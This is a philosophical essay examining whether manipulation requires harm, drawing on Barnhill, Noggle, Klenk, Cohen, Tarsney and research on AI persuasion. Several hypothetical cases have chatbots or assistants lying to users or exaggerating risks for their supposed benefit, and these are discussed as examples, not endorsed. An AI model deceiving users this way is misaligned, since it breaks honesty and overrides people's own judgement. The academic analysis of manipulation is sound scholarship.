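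If that is right, people can manipulate others with good arguments. But Jacques's death can't be what makes James a manipulator. Suppose Jacques had heard the same arguments from a philosophy lecturer who knew nothing about him, and had then killed himself. The lecturer would have caused the same harm with the same words, without manipulating him. James differs from the lecturer because he wanted Jacques to die and gave him the arguments for that reason.

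Two more of Gorin's cases need not involve harm. In one, a man plans to lie to you in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, Green, a presidential candidate, cares only about global warming and knows she can't win if she makes it central to her campaign. She adopts popular policies on other issues, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones. He thinks that the man and Green both act manipulatively, even though they give people good reasons.

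One could reply that none of these people was really honest. The man lets you believe he is trustworthy, and Green lets voters misunderstand what she most wants to do. James presumably lets Jacques think he is interested in the truth about God. If James had begun by admitting that he wanted the inheritance, his behaviour would have been just as vile, but harder to call manipulation.

This reply could make the argument circular. If we call persuasion dishonest whenever it seems manipulative, then honest persuasion is never manipulation by definition. And not every hidden motive misleads people about something important. A doctor who recommends the right drug and keeps the consultation short because he wants to get home for dinner isn't manipulating his patient.

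The argument needs only one case in which honest influence harms someone without manipulating her. The doctor who gave accurate odds for the risky treatment and the man who persuaded his friend to donate a kidney are both examples, and neither had a secret plan.

### Paternalism and foreseen harm

Honest persuasion can be objectionable without being manipulation. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to run her life, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on her own affairs. For example, a father might send his 35-year-old daughter, an accountant, a four-page explanation of why she should save for retirement. Everything in it is correct, but it annoys her so much that she cuts her pension contributions.

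Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with persuasion like this. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that rational persuasion is paternalistic, if at all, because it interferes with how someone forms her beliefs in order to improve them. But the daughter knows exactly what her father is doing and why. He has left her worse off, and she can accuse him of condescension, but it would be odd for her to say he manipulated her.

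A persuader who foresees the harm is harder to judge. Suppose an adviser accurately tells a client that shares usually do better than savings accounts over 30 years. He knows that she sold all her shares in a panic during each of the last three crashes and would probably do it again, so she would be better off with a savings account. If he keeps this to himself, his general point about shares misleads her about her own prospects, and he may well be manipulating her, particularly if he earns a commission. If he tells her and she buys the shares anyway, he has been honest, even if she loses money as he expected.

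An honest persuader should therefore share his reasons for expecting harm if they bear on the decision. This doesn't help when the information itself does the harm, as when a warning about nausea causes nausea. Even then, a doctor can tell patients about the nocebo effect, ask how much they want to know, and leave out minor side effects only if they agree. According to *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients’ Need for Information About Antidepressants*, most patients wanted to hear about all possible side effects, and they agreed to adjusted information only after learning about the nocebo effect.

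Some honest persuaders want to do harm. Suppose a man dislikes his brother's wife and shows her complete and genuine proof that her husband is having an affair, hoping to make her miserable, and he succeeds. This is cruel, but he wanted her to see the truth and respond to it as most people would, so it isn't clearly manipulation. Someone who thinks that James manipulated Jacques may disagree, but they would be relying on the harm the man intended, which is a different test from whether harm happened or was likely. The police officers who told the widow the truth could foresee her pain just as well as he could foresee his sister-in-law's, but they didn't want her to suffer.

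### Tests that look only at outcomes

Barnhill's definition and the EU's AI Act both require a manipulative method, so neither has to count any of these examples of honest persuasion as manipulation. The patient who took the risky treatment had accurate beliefs and a reasonable hope, and the widow's grief was a fitting response to what had happened.

A test for manipulation that measures only outcomes gives wrong results. Suppose testers have two chatbots each recommend the risky treatment to 1,000 patients. One chatbot gives the true odds, and the other tells every patient that the treatment is completely safe.

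| | Honest chatbot | Lying chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who accept the treatment | 600 | 900 |
| Patients who gain 10 points | 540 | 810 |
| Patients who lose 30 points | 60 | 90 |
| Average change across all 1,000 patients | +3.6 | +5.4 |

If the testers count every conversation that ended badly as manipulation, they will wrongly accuse the honest chatbot 60 times. They will also miss 910 of the lying chatbot's 1,000 lies, because those patients either gained from the treatment or refused it. If they compare average outcomes, neither chatbot seems to manipulate anyone, and the lying one looks like the better adviser. The testers would have to read the conversations to find out which chatbot lied.

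## Whether being manipulated is itself a harm

People who think that manipulation always involves harm can answer the examples of helpful nudges and benevolent lies by saying that the method harms the target, whatever happens afterwards. Or they can say that manipulative methods usually harm people, even if they sometimes help.

A case in *Manipulation and Influence* gives some support to both replies. A heavy smoker believes in conspiracy theories. His friend, who doesn't, tells him that nicotine is a government drug that makes people more susceptible to mind control, and the smoker quits. His lungs are better off, but he has added another false belief to the conspiracy theories he already held.

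### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which comes from the result of persuasion, from process harm, which comes from its manipulative elements. Process harm occurs when an influence bypasses or works against someone's rational decision-making, or otherwise exploits their biases. The smoker suffers an outcome harm if he later refuses a vaccine because he trusts the government even less than before, and a process harm if the lie harmed him as soon as he believed it, before he did anything.

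On their account, honest persuasion can cause only outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder.

| | Honest persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Process harm | No | Yes, to the target's autonomy, cognitive integrity or both |
| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible |

The "No" in the table is nearly true by definition. El-Sayed and colleagues add that someone who argues in a language or jargon his listener can't understand isn't really using rational persuasion, but something closer to disguised manipulation. So if an apparently honest argument did damage someone's ability to decide, the researchers could reclassify it as manipulation.

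Akbulut and colleagues build on this distinction in a Google DeepMind study. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation", the phrase in their title, interchangeably. They define manipulation as bypassing or weakening someone's ability to reason, and they hold that it always creates process harm. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against her interests. By this account, the friend who lied to the woman with the lump caused her process harm but no outcome harm.

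They say that manipulation always creates process harm because it doesn't respect the target's deliberation and "actively tries to subvert it". But an attempt to subvert someone's deliberation can fail. Suppose the woman had known that her employer required no check-up, and had laughed at her friend's lie. She would have been no worse off than if he had said nothing, so on the usual comparative definition of harm, he would not have harmed her. If his attempt still caused process harm, then process harm is not harm in the usual sense.

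Process harm may seem like harm because the process seems wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues start from the common view that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong because it fails to respect people's autonomy, and they conclude that on many accounts some harm is inherent in the process. That conclusion needs a further argument, because it is possible to wrong people without harming them. In Korsgaard's example, a thief steals a woman's voter registration card and votes exactly as she would have, which wrongs her without changing the result.

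### A dilemma for process harm

If damage to someone's decision-making ("process harm") counts as a harm, then the lie to the woman with the lump is no longer an example of manipulation without harm. But we can't use process harm to find out whether her friend manipulated her, because we can only identify it by seeing that he deceived her, and the deception is already our reason for calling it manipulation. Including process harm in the definition of manipulation would be redundant, like defining burglary as entering a building to steal and thereby causing "entry harm".

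El-Sayed and colleagues think that personalising a message involves little process harm in itself, since good advice should suit the person who gets it. An assistant can draw on a user's history of burnout to give her good reasons to take a break. It could also use another user's anxiety to frighten him. We can tell that only the second user suffers process harm because we know how the assistant influenced each of them.

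Now suppose that damage to decision-making is not a harm. Then the friend's lie did the woman a lot of good and little or no harm, so it remains a counterexample to the harm criterion.

A defender could try to avoid this dilemma by measuring the damage separately from the method. Researchers could ask people to explain the risks of a decision before and after a conversation, and call the conversation manipulative only if they had become worse at it. Whether a conversation caused process harm would then be an empirical question. But this test would often give the wrong answer. It would miss the manipulation of the woman with the lump, who would reason as well as ever except about her employer's rules. It could also count the police as manipulating the widow, who might be unable to make a sensible decision for months after they truthfully told her how her husband died.

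El-Sayed and colleagues also describe a slower effect, which they call autonomy harm. It occurs when an AI system manipulates people into relying on it for important choices about work or relationships, until they know less about their own circumstances, think less clearly, and no longer want to think for themselves. This would be a serious harm, and researchers could look for it without first deciding whether anyone had been manipulated. But it probably takes months or years, so a single lie may not cause it. An honest assistant could also cause it. A man who gets excellent, well-explained career advice from an assistant for five years may lose the habit of working out what he wants.

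Another question is how much process harm a definition should require. If it requires *overall* harm, the surgeon who distracted his patient with a photograph still didn't manipulate her, unless the process harm outweighed the twenty years of life she gained.

Requiring harm in only one respect would be more plausible, but the definition would then have to say which respect matters, because almost any influence is bad for people in some respect. When a friend honestly persuades a woman to see a doctor, she loses an afternoon, but he hasn't manipulated her. If the relevant harm is damage to a person's decision-making through deception or the exploitation of a weakness, the definition is once again about the method.

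This is not a serious problem for El-Sayed and colleagues, because they define manipulation by its method. They use the idea of process harm to draw attention to how AI systems influence people. In their view, companies have focused on outcomes, which can be hard to foresee and vary from person to person. For example, tracking calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight.

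### Whether the target loses welfare

Process harm could still be a real harm, even if it doesn't help identify manipulation. One way to test this is to compare two lives that differ only in the method of influence. In the first, the woman with the lump goes to the doctor because her friend lied to her, and she never discovers the lie. In the second, he persuades her with honest reasons. She goes on the same day, has the same treatment and lives just as long. If process harm is a loss of welfare, the first life must be worse for her, at least slightly.

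Whether being manipulated is itself a harm depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of this into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter. The woman's two lives feel much the same, so on this view they are about equally good, and the lie itself did her no harm. If she had found out and been furious, her anger would have been bad for her, but the discovery would have caused that harm. Hedonists can therefore say that manipulation often makes people miserable, but not that it is bad for everyone it happens to.

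According to desire theories, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, which can depend on facts she never learns. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit imagines being a parent who doesn't know that his children's lives have gone badly, partly because of his own mistakes. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, so his life has gone worse according to the version he calls the Success Theory. He compares this to deception, which is bad for him if he strongly wants not to be deceived, even if he never finds out.

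If the woman with the lump wanted her friends never to deceive her, her first life is slightly worse than her second, and this real loss of welfare comes from the method. Most people probably have some such desire, but not everyone does. Imagine a retired card player who thinks fooling people is part of the fun of life and doesn't mind being fooled. If a friend lies to get him to a doctor, the lie frustrates no desire of his. A desire theorist would have to say he suffered no process harm, but his friend seems to have manipulated him just as much.

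A further difficulty arises if people want not to be *manipulated*. If manipulation requires harm, and the only harm is the frustration of this desire, we can't tell whether someone manipulated the woman until we know whether he frustrated her desire, and we can't tell that until we know whether he manipulated her. We could avoid this circularity by describing the desire more precisely, for example as a desire that nobody lie to her or play on her fears, but then we would be describing methods again.

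Objective list theories, which hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, give the best support to process harm. White explains that the bad things might include being manipulated or deceived. Hooker describes a list of goods that contains pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. In the life with the lie, the woman lacks a piece of knowledge about why she went to the doctor, and perhaps a little autonomy.

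If manipulation is on the list of bad things, the theory implies that it always harms people in one respect. But the list doesn't explain what manipulation is, so we need a definition before we can apply the theory. If the list instead counts autonomy as a good, we have to ask whether each trick reduces it. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall treats autonomy as part of well-being and describes autonomous people as leading their lives "at least to some substantial extent, on their own terms". A single lie about a check-up hardly prevents a woman from doing that. An early death from cancer would prevent it, and a husband who deceived her about their money for twenty years might too.

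The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators don't take away people's ability to choose, and usually depend on their choosing. One reply is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen. That reply works for a con man's victim, but the woman with the lump presumably wanted to live, and her false belief helped her do so. Some manipulation even protects a person's autonomy.

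People can also value autonomy highly without considering it part of welfare. Wall mentions the common view that a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment, even when the treatment would clearly be in her overall interest. Suppose the doctor treats her against her will, and she lives happily for another thirty years. People who hold this view would say that he wronged her, but they need not say that he made her life worse. They could say the same of someone who manipulated her into agreeing.

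In that case, "process harm" is another name for a wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* separates wrongs from harms. The Kantian objection is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist objection is that outsiders are likely to choose badly for them. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, notes that dignity could be part of welfare or a wholly independent value. If it is part of welfare, an insult to someone's dignity makes her life worse even if she never notices.

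Someone who cares only about welfare can also explain why the method matters without calling it a harm in every case. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, Baron argues that good reflection is open-minded and helps people achieve their goals, and that manipulation is bad because its purpose is to prevent such reflection or the choice it would lead to. But the woman with the lump was refusing to think about it, and good reflection would have sent her to the doctor, so her friend's lie did her little harm. Baron wants a clearer distinction between good and bad manipulation, and the friend's lie could count as good.

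Fraud law also separates a dishonest method from the harm it does. Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, points out that the law gives no remedy for fraud that causes no harm, and argues that it should treat manipulation the same way. This rule would exclude nothing if every deception were harmful simply because of its method.

### Methods that usually do harm

The other way to keep harm in the definition is to say that manipulative methods *usually* harm people. This allows for manipulation that helps its target, so it means giving up the claim that being manipulated is always a harm. Barnhill's definition takes this approach by using the word "typically". The smoker's friend can count as a manipulator because false beliefs typically do people no good, even though this one probably added years to the smoker's life.

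We can reasonably define something by what it usually does. We call arsenic a poison because of its usual effects, and it remains one when doctors use a compound of it to treat leukaemia. A defender of the harm criterion can likewise say that deception counts as manipulation because it usually harms people, even if it sometimes benefits them.

El-Sayed and colleagues give a reason to expect manipulative methods to do harm. These methods exploit people's biases, which limits people's ability to make a well-informed choice and so makes a bad choice more likely. This is plausible when people would otherwise have chosen well, but less convincing when they were about to make a serious mistake, which is when well-meaning friends and doctors are most tempted to manipulate them.

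A harder problem is deciding which kind of method an influence belongs to. Chemistry settles whether a powder contains arsenic, but there are many ways to classify a lie. Suppose researchers could follow up 1,000 lies and see how the targets fared:

| Kind of lie | Number of lies | Targets left worse off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lies | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Lies meant to help the target | 200 | 90 | 45% |
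| Lies that send a sick person to a doctor | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The friend's lie to the woman with the lump fits the descriptions in all three rows, but only the first describes a kind of lie that usually does harm. If manipulation is influence of a typically harmful kind, we can't say whether the friend manipulated her until we decide which description to use.

If we describe the friend's lie in enough detail, the description will fit only the lie he told her that morning. "Typically" would then mean no more than what happened in her case, and the harm criterion would again face the original counterexample. So the most specific description fails, though it may seem the fairest because it takes the most into account. The broadest description is no better, since it would group the lie with every other attempt to influence someone, including good advice. Philosophers who define knowledge as true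 belief from a reliable method face a similar difficulty, known as the generality problem.

A reasonable compromise is to classify influences by how they work on the mind, for example through false belief, misplaced guilt or exaggerated fear, and to ignore the influencer's aims and the results. This puts the friend's lie with the con man's, which seems right. But Barnhill's definition already requires a fault of this sort in the target's beliefs, desires or emotions. If nearly all such faults are typically bad for people, the self-interest clause makes little difference. It matters only for faults that usually benefit people, and its classifications are most doubtful in those cases.

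It is also unclear whether "typically" refers to most people or to the average effect. Suppose a trick leaves 95 out of 100 people better off by 1 point each and the other 5 worse off by 40 points each. The average change is (95 × 1 − 5 × 40) / 100 = −1.05 points, so the trick helps most people but does more harm than good overall.

Whether a form of influence is typically harmful can also depend on which group of people we consider. Suppose an app secretly exaggerates the calories in every meal. Most of its users want to lose weight, and the false figures help them do it safely, so the exaggeration is typically helpful for its users in general. For patients in a clinic for eating disorders, it would typically be harmful, because eating less is dangerous for many of them. But the app deceives both groups in the same way, so it would be strange if it manipulated only the patients.

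### Tricks that usually help

Suppose a running app tells tired users that they have one kilometre left when they have two. The company finds that 80 percent of these users finish their run, compared with 60 percent of those who hear the truth. Injuries are no more common, and the runners become fitter, as they hoped to. The trick is typically good for the people it works on, and likely to be good for any particular runner who has no special reason to stop.

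If we classify the trick as understating how far people still have to run, neither "typically" nor "likely" applies, and the app doesn't manipulate anyone by Barnhill's definition. But it tells people something false to get them to do what they would otherwise have refused to do. A runner who checked a map and saw this could fairly call the app manipulative, even if he was pleased with his time.

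A defender could classify the trick more broadly, as giving people false beliefs about their situation. This is typically bad for them, so the app would manipulate its users after all. But it seems only fair to classify other influences just as broadly, and then the adviser who stirred up the president's malice would be a manipulator too, which Barnhill denies. We could describe the app broadly and the adviser narrowly so that only the app counts as a manipulator, but we would be choosing those descriptions because we had already decided who was a manipulator.

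The defender could instead accept that the app manipulates nobody. Some helpful tricks make this easier to believe. A father teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle may call out "I've got you!" after he has let go, and few people would accuse him of anything. The same conclusion is harder to accept for the carer who used a man's false belief about his dead wife to get him into the bath. If such lies usually spare people distress, this standard implies that she didn't manipulate him.

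Accepting this also makes manipulation depend on what other people do. Suppose health apps told so many helpful lies that nine out of ten lies people heard did them good, and lying was no longer typically harmful. A con man would still be a manipulator, because his own lies would likely harm his victims. But a man who falsely told a sick friend that her employer required a check-up would no longer be manipulating her, although the same lie, told for the same reason a few years earlier, would have been manipulation.

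## Definitions without harm, tested on the same cases

If harm does not define manipulation, something else has to. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that leave out harm to the target, and three cases help to show how they differ:

- A hospital canteen manager moves the fruit beside the till and the pastries to a low shelf, because he knows people will then buy more fruit. He tells nobody. A nurse who would have bought a croissant buys an apple and is slightly healthier for it.
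- The friend tells the woman with the lump his lie about a compulsory check-up, and it saves her life.
- The financial adviser gives his honest recommendation, and his client loses a fifth of her savings.

If manipulation meant causing actual harm, the adviser would be the only manipulator here. A better definition should count the friend as a manipulator but not the adviser. People reasonably disagree about whether the canteen manager manipulates anyone by moving fruit, so a definition can classify him either way.

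### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. They call an influence hidden if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. Klenk points out that, by this standard, someone whose target notices the influence has only tried to manipulate her.

Under this definition, the adviser did not manipulate anyone, because the adviser hid nothing that mattered. Whether the other two cases count as manipulation depends on what has to be hidden. The nurse can see the fruit but doesn't know that its position affects what she buys. The woman doesn't know that her friend invented the rule to get her to a doctor. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* argues that the definition needs to specify whether the target must be unaware of the intended result,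 the psychological mechanism or how the influence came about.

Unlike a harm criterion, this definition doesn't require anyone to decide what is good for the nurse. But nagging is a serious problem for it. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times in a week isn't hiding anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly count nagging as manipulation. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, but the teenager's parents know he intends to get a phone.

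Guilt trips can be just as open. Klenk discusses Barnhill's example of Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires harm could deny that he manipulated her, since she may be no worse off at home. Klenk therefore adds a case of Gorin's in which the harm is great. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other hides nothing. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of getting drunk, until she relapses and loses the promotion.

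Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how the target reacts. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in the car. Under the definition, the salesman manipulates the buyer if the buyer misses the appeal to his pride but not if he recognises it, even though the salesman says the same thing either way. An actual-harm criterion has a similar fault, since whether the friend's lie counts as manipulation would depend on what the doctor finds.

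### Induced mistakes

In 2025, Noggle developed his 1996 test of ideal settings into a "Mistake Account" that also covers pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, or an akratic choice, which a person makes against her own better judgement. Parents who buy the phone just to stop the nagging, while still thinking they shouldn't, make the second kind of mistake.

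It isn't clear that all pressure works this way. Klenk describes a terrible cook who tells his wife to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself. If she eats it because she would rather have a bad lunch than see him injured, she is following her better judgement. Klenk still counts this as a paradigm case of manipulation, though some people might call it coercion.

Any account based on mistakes has to say which standard determines what counts as a mistake. *Manipulative Actions* considers three: an objective standard, the target's own, and the influencer's. Noggle chooses the influencer's for two reasons. The first is that lying works the same way, because a person lies if he says what he believes is false, even if it is true. The second is that a rule against manipulation is of little use if people can't tell when they are breaking it. Others, such as the philosopher Jason Hanna, prefer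 an objective standard.

Two changes to the friend's story show how an objective standard for what counts as a mistake differs from the influencer's own standard. In the first, the friend has misread an email and sincerely believes that her employer requires a check-up. An objective standard seems to make him a manipulator because the belief he gives her is false, but by his own standard he isn't one. In the second, he invents the rule, not knowing that her employer introduced it that morning. The belief he gives her is true, so by an objective standard he has induced no mistake, but by his own standard he has tried to induce one. The influencer's standard gives the more sensible answer in both cases.

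It also has the drawback that sincere people can't act manipulatively. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not acting manipulatively, though he may be doing something worse. The same goes for a child who sulks because he really believes that his wishes matter more than everyone else's. And a computer program that has no view about what anyone ought to believe couldn't manipulate people. An objective standard would cover the program, but it might also cover the dietitian who recommended walnuts to a man with an unknown allergy, because the dietitian led the man to believe falsely that walnuts would do him good.

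The original versions of the friend's lie and the adviser's recommendation don't cause this trouble. By either standard, the friend induced a mistake and the adviser didn't, and we can judge this before anyone knows about the cancer or the fall in the market.

Philosophers disagree about whether the canteen manager manipulates his customers. Noggle thinks a nudge is manipulative if it works by drawing attention to something that doesn't matter to the choice, such as where the food is. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, replies that the customers aren't making a mistake, because nobody can examine everything and someone with a short lunch break may sensibly take what is in front of her. Klenk adds that the manager is trying to get people to eat fruit, not to make them choose badly, and at most accepts their inattention as a side effect.

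Cohen also describes manipulation that seems to involve no mistake. A beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father often gives to charity and wants to set an example for his children, so he gives. He acts on his own values, but the beggar has skillfully manipulated him.

In another of Cohen's examples, Michael rightly thinks that Rachel should take a master's degree. He plans to take one himself, but she has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does. So he gives her his reasons in a flat, unenthusiastic voice so that she won't guess his plan. Cohen considers this manipulative even though the trick prevents a mistake. If that is correct, Noggle's account leaves out some beneficial manipulation, because it covers benevolent lies but not tricks that help people think or choose better.

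### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own definition concerns why someone chose a particular method. A person manipulates someone, according to Klenk, if he does two things:

- He aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The friend fits this description well. The woman had an excellent reason to see a doctor, and he cared about it a great deal, but the lie he chose did nothing to show her that reason. The canteen manager fits too, if he moved the fruit only because that would sell more of it. Klenk explicitly includes people who arrange choices for others' good when they pick whatever method is most effective, so doing good does not stop either man from being a manipulator.

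By Klenk's definition, whether the adviser manipulated his client depends on why he explained the fund's risks, not on her loss. If he wanted her to understand them, he didn't manipulate her. But if he would happily have flattered or frightened her, and told her the truth only because he had noticed that she buys from people who seem honest, then he did manipulate her, even though he said the same words.

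This definition also suits software, because we can ask what a method is *for* without asking what anyone intended. Suppose a health app tests five messages and keeps the one that gets the most users to book a check-up. If that message tells users they should be ashamed of themselves, it seems right to call the app manipulative. But the winner might be a clear explanation of the risks. That choice would be just as careless, because the app would have kept the shaming message if it had worked better. Yet it seems odd to say that the app manipulated people by clearly explaining the risks.

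Klenk accepts a broad definition because it is morally neutral, and thinks that parents often manipulate small children without doing anything wrong. In a later version, Klenk also counts people as manipulators if their method would not in fact reveal reasons. That seems to include a doctor who tries hard to explain an operation but only confuses her patient, even though she is being clumsy rather than manipulative.

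Gorin's account is similar but pays more attention to motives. As Cohen quotes it, one person manipulates another by deliberately influencing her to do something, without coercion, if one of these conditions holds:

- He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but that reason doesn't motivate him.
- Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to do it in light of some other reason.
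- He uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing or background music.

Read literally, the third condition describes the friend exactly, since he wanted the woman to go because of the lump but got her to go because of her employer. The fourth covers the canteen manager. The adviser doesn't count as manipulating his client if the client's interests motivated him, but he does if he cared only about his fee. The second condition lets Gorin say that people sometimes manipulate others with good reasons.

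Cohen thinks these conditions cover too much. A pat on the shoulder can encourage a colleague without giving her any reason to feel encouraged, but that is hardly manipulation. Motives also matter less than Gorin's account suggests. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully says that she would meet useful people there. He also hopes that she will bring a friend of hers whom he likes. Cohen doesn't consider this manipulative, because she asked for advice and got good advice. In a second version, David knows that Dina is attracted to him, and he approaches her with the same advice for the same hidden reason. Cohen thinks David does manipulate her in this case. Gorin's definition doesn't explain why it matters who started the conversation.

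### A concept without a strict definition

Cohen concludes from such cases that manipulation has no strict definition. We can't identify it by the method or the result alone. A teacher may give beginners a simplified and slightly false explanation without manipulating them. But someone can manipulate a listener by using a flawless proof to confuse her, knowing that she can't follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so.

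Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept with ten criteria, none of them necessary. An influence that meets more of them is a more typical case of manipulation. The criteria include getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, hiding what one is doing, acting for one's own sake and making the target a pawn in a larger plan. Another is "effect on the target", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as meaning *unwanted* effects.

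Harm therefore still plays a small role, to the extent that people don't want to be harmed. Compare the friend with a con man who invents an employer's rule to get a woman's bank details. Both study their target, hide their purpose and use her respect for authority. The con man also acts for his own sake and leaves her worse off, so his lie is a more typical case of manipulation, but the friend's lie still has enough of the features to count. The adviser's recommendation doesn't count, because it had an unwanted effect but almost none of the other features. Moving the fruit is probably a weak case, because the manager planned it and told nobody but hardly engaged with anyone's thinking.

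The problem with luck remains to a small degree. If a car hits the woman outside the clinic, the friend's lie has an extra feature of manipulation that it would have lacked if she had gone home safely. This matters much less than it would under an actual-harm criterion, because such an accident makes his lie at most a slightly more typical case of manipulation and can't make an innocent remark manipulative.

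Cohen gives up necessary conditions, so he can accept nearly every example that causes trouble for the other accounts. But his list can't settle disagreements. Two people can agree on which features moving the fruit has and still disagree about whether it is manipulation. Cohen believes that we recognise manipulation by something like perception, and that there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

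### Choices people would endorse

People who test chatbots need something more definite. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes definitions for AI-generated text that researchers could in principle apply by experiment. Because an AI system's beliefs and intentions are hard to establish, the definitions concern only a statement's effect on the person who receives it. Tarsney wants them to be stricter than the standards we apply to people, because an AI system can write personal messages to millions of people at once and may be able to mislead them without saying anything false.

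Tarsney rejects what he calls an objective standard, which counts a statement as manipulative if it leads someone to act in ways that are in fact harmful, or that are likely to be harmful given her evidence. The harm can be to her own interests or to the moral good. He objects that this standard would permit AI systems to trick people for their own good, and perhaps even require it. For example, a system might hide evidence about vaccines' side effects so that people keep the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate how quickly exercise improves people's health.

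Under the objective standard, a rule against manipulation could require an assistant to deceive someone. Suppose a man asks an assistant how soon he will feel fitter. If it truthfully says three months, he will give up exercising, but if it says two weeks, he will carry on. Under this standard, the honest answer is manipulative because it leads him to give up exercising, which is bad for him.

Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he doesn't want AI systems to practise it. In practice, the systems' developers or regulators would have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. He adds that paternalism is generally unnecessary where such judgements aren't controversial. That seems too optimistic, since hardly anyone denies that smoking is bad for people or that a doctor should look at a lump, yet people still smoke and avoid doctors. But his main point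 doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that is allowed to trick its users whenever it thinks they will benefit has a great deal of power over them, even if it is usually right.

His own definitions ask what the person herself would endorse:

- A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to leave a person's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions".
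- It is manipulative if it tends to do the same to a choice of hers, so that she acts less as she would endorse in those conditions.

Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it. She doesn't have to understand the information or reason well. Tarsney keeps the requirements modest so that researchers could put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude, without first deciding what they should conclude.

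If she were fully informed, she might not do the same thing she would endorse for herself now. A woman who knows little about a drug should probably read about it before taking it, but she wouldn't need to if she already had all the information. So the question is what she would, if informed, consider appropriate for someone who knows only what she actually knows.

"Further" means further than before the statement. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her roof needs replacing, but under semi-ideal conditions would put it at 40 percent. A statement that raises her estimate to 90 percent is deceptive, because it moves her from 20 points off to 50. For choices, Tarsney compares what she does with what she would have done if the system had said nothing. The statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that she would, under semi-ideal conditions, consider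 worse.

This is still quite close to a harm criterion, because it compares where people end up with where they would otherwise have been. But the target, once informed, decides what counts as worse, and that solves several problems. The woman who kept $5,000 because of a lie about a charity's director ended up richer, but she would not have endorsed her decision if she had known the facts, so the lie was manipulative. The friend's accurate case for donating a kidney left the donor worse off, but she would endorse her decision, so the friend did not manipulate her. The adviser did not manipulate his client if she would still have endorsed buying the fund after seeing everything public at the time.

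Benevolent lies are a harder test. Suppose an AI assistant, rather than a friend, tells the woman with the lump that her employer requires a check-up. The statement is deceptive about her employer's rules. But if she had seen all the evidence about lumps and had time to think, she would almost certainly endorse going to the doctor. So by Tarsney's definition the lie isn't manipulative with respect to that choice.

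Tarsney seems to accept this kind of result. He criticises Kenton and colleagues for counting influence as manipulation because it bypasses deliberation. He says a system might use people's intuitions or mental shortcuts to lead them to "wise beliefs and choices". He thinks we should ask instead whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

Tarsney's definition therefore protects people from tricks that serve someone else's idea of their good, but not from tricks that serve their own idea of it. Suppose an assistant lies to frighten a smoker into quitting. If he has read all the evidence, thought about it for months and still prefers to smoke, the lie is manipulation under Tarsney's definition but not under the objective one. If he would endorse quitting, it isn't manipulation under either.

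His definition of deception makes up for much of this, since he wants to guard against both. The assistant in the cancer case exaggerated 1,000 people's risk, so that 750 of them saw a doctor instead of 250. Suppose that, under semi-ideal conditions, 650 of the 750 would endorse seeing the doctor and nobody else would.

| | True figure | False figure |
|---|---|---|
| People who see a doctor | 250 | 750 |
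| People who would endorse going but stay at home | 400 | 0 |
| People who go but would not endorse it | 0 | 100 |

If researchers looked only at people's choices, they would conclude that the false figure did more good than harm, since 400 people moved towards the choice they would endorse and 100 moved away from it. If they also asked people what they thought their risk was, they would find that the assistant had deceived everyone who believed the figure.

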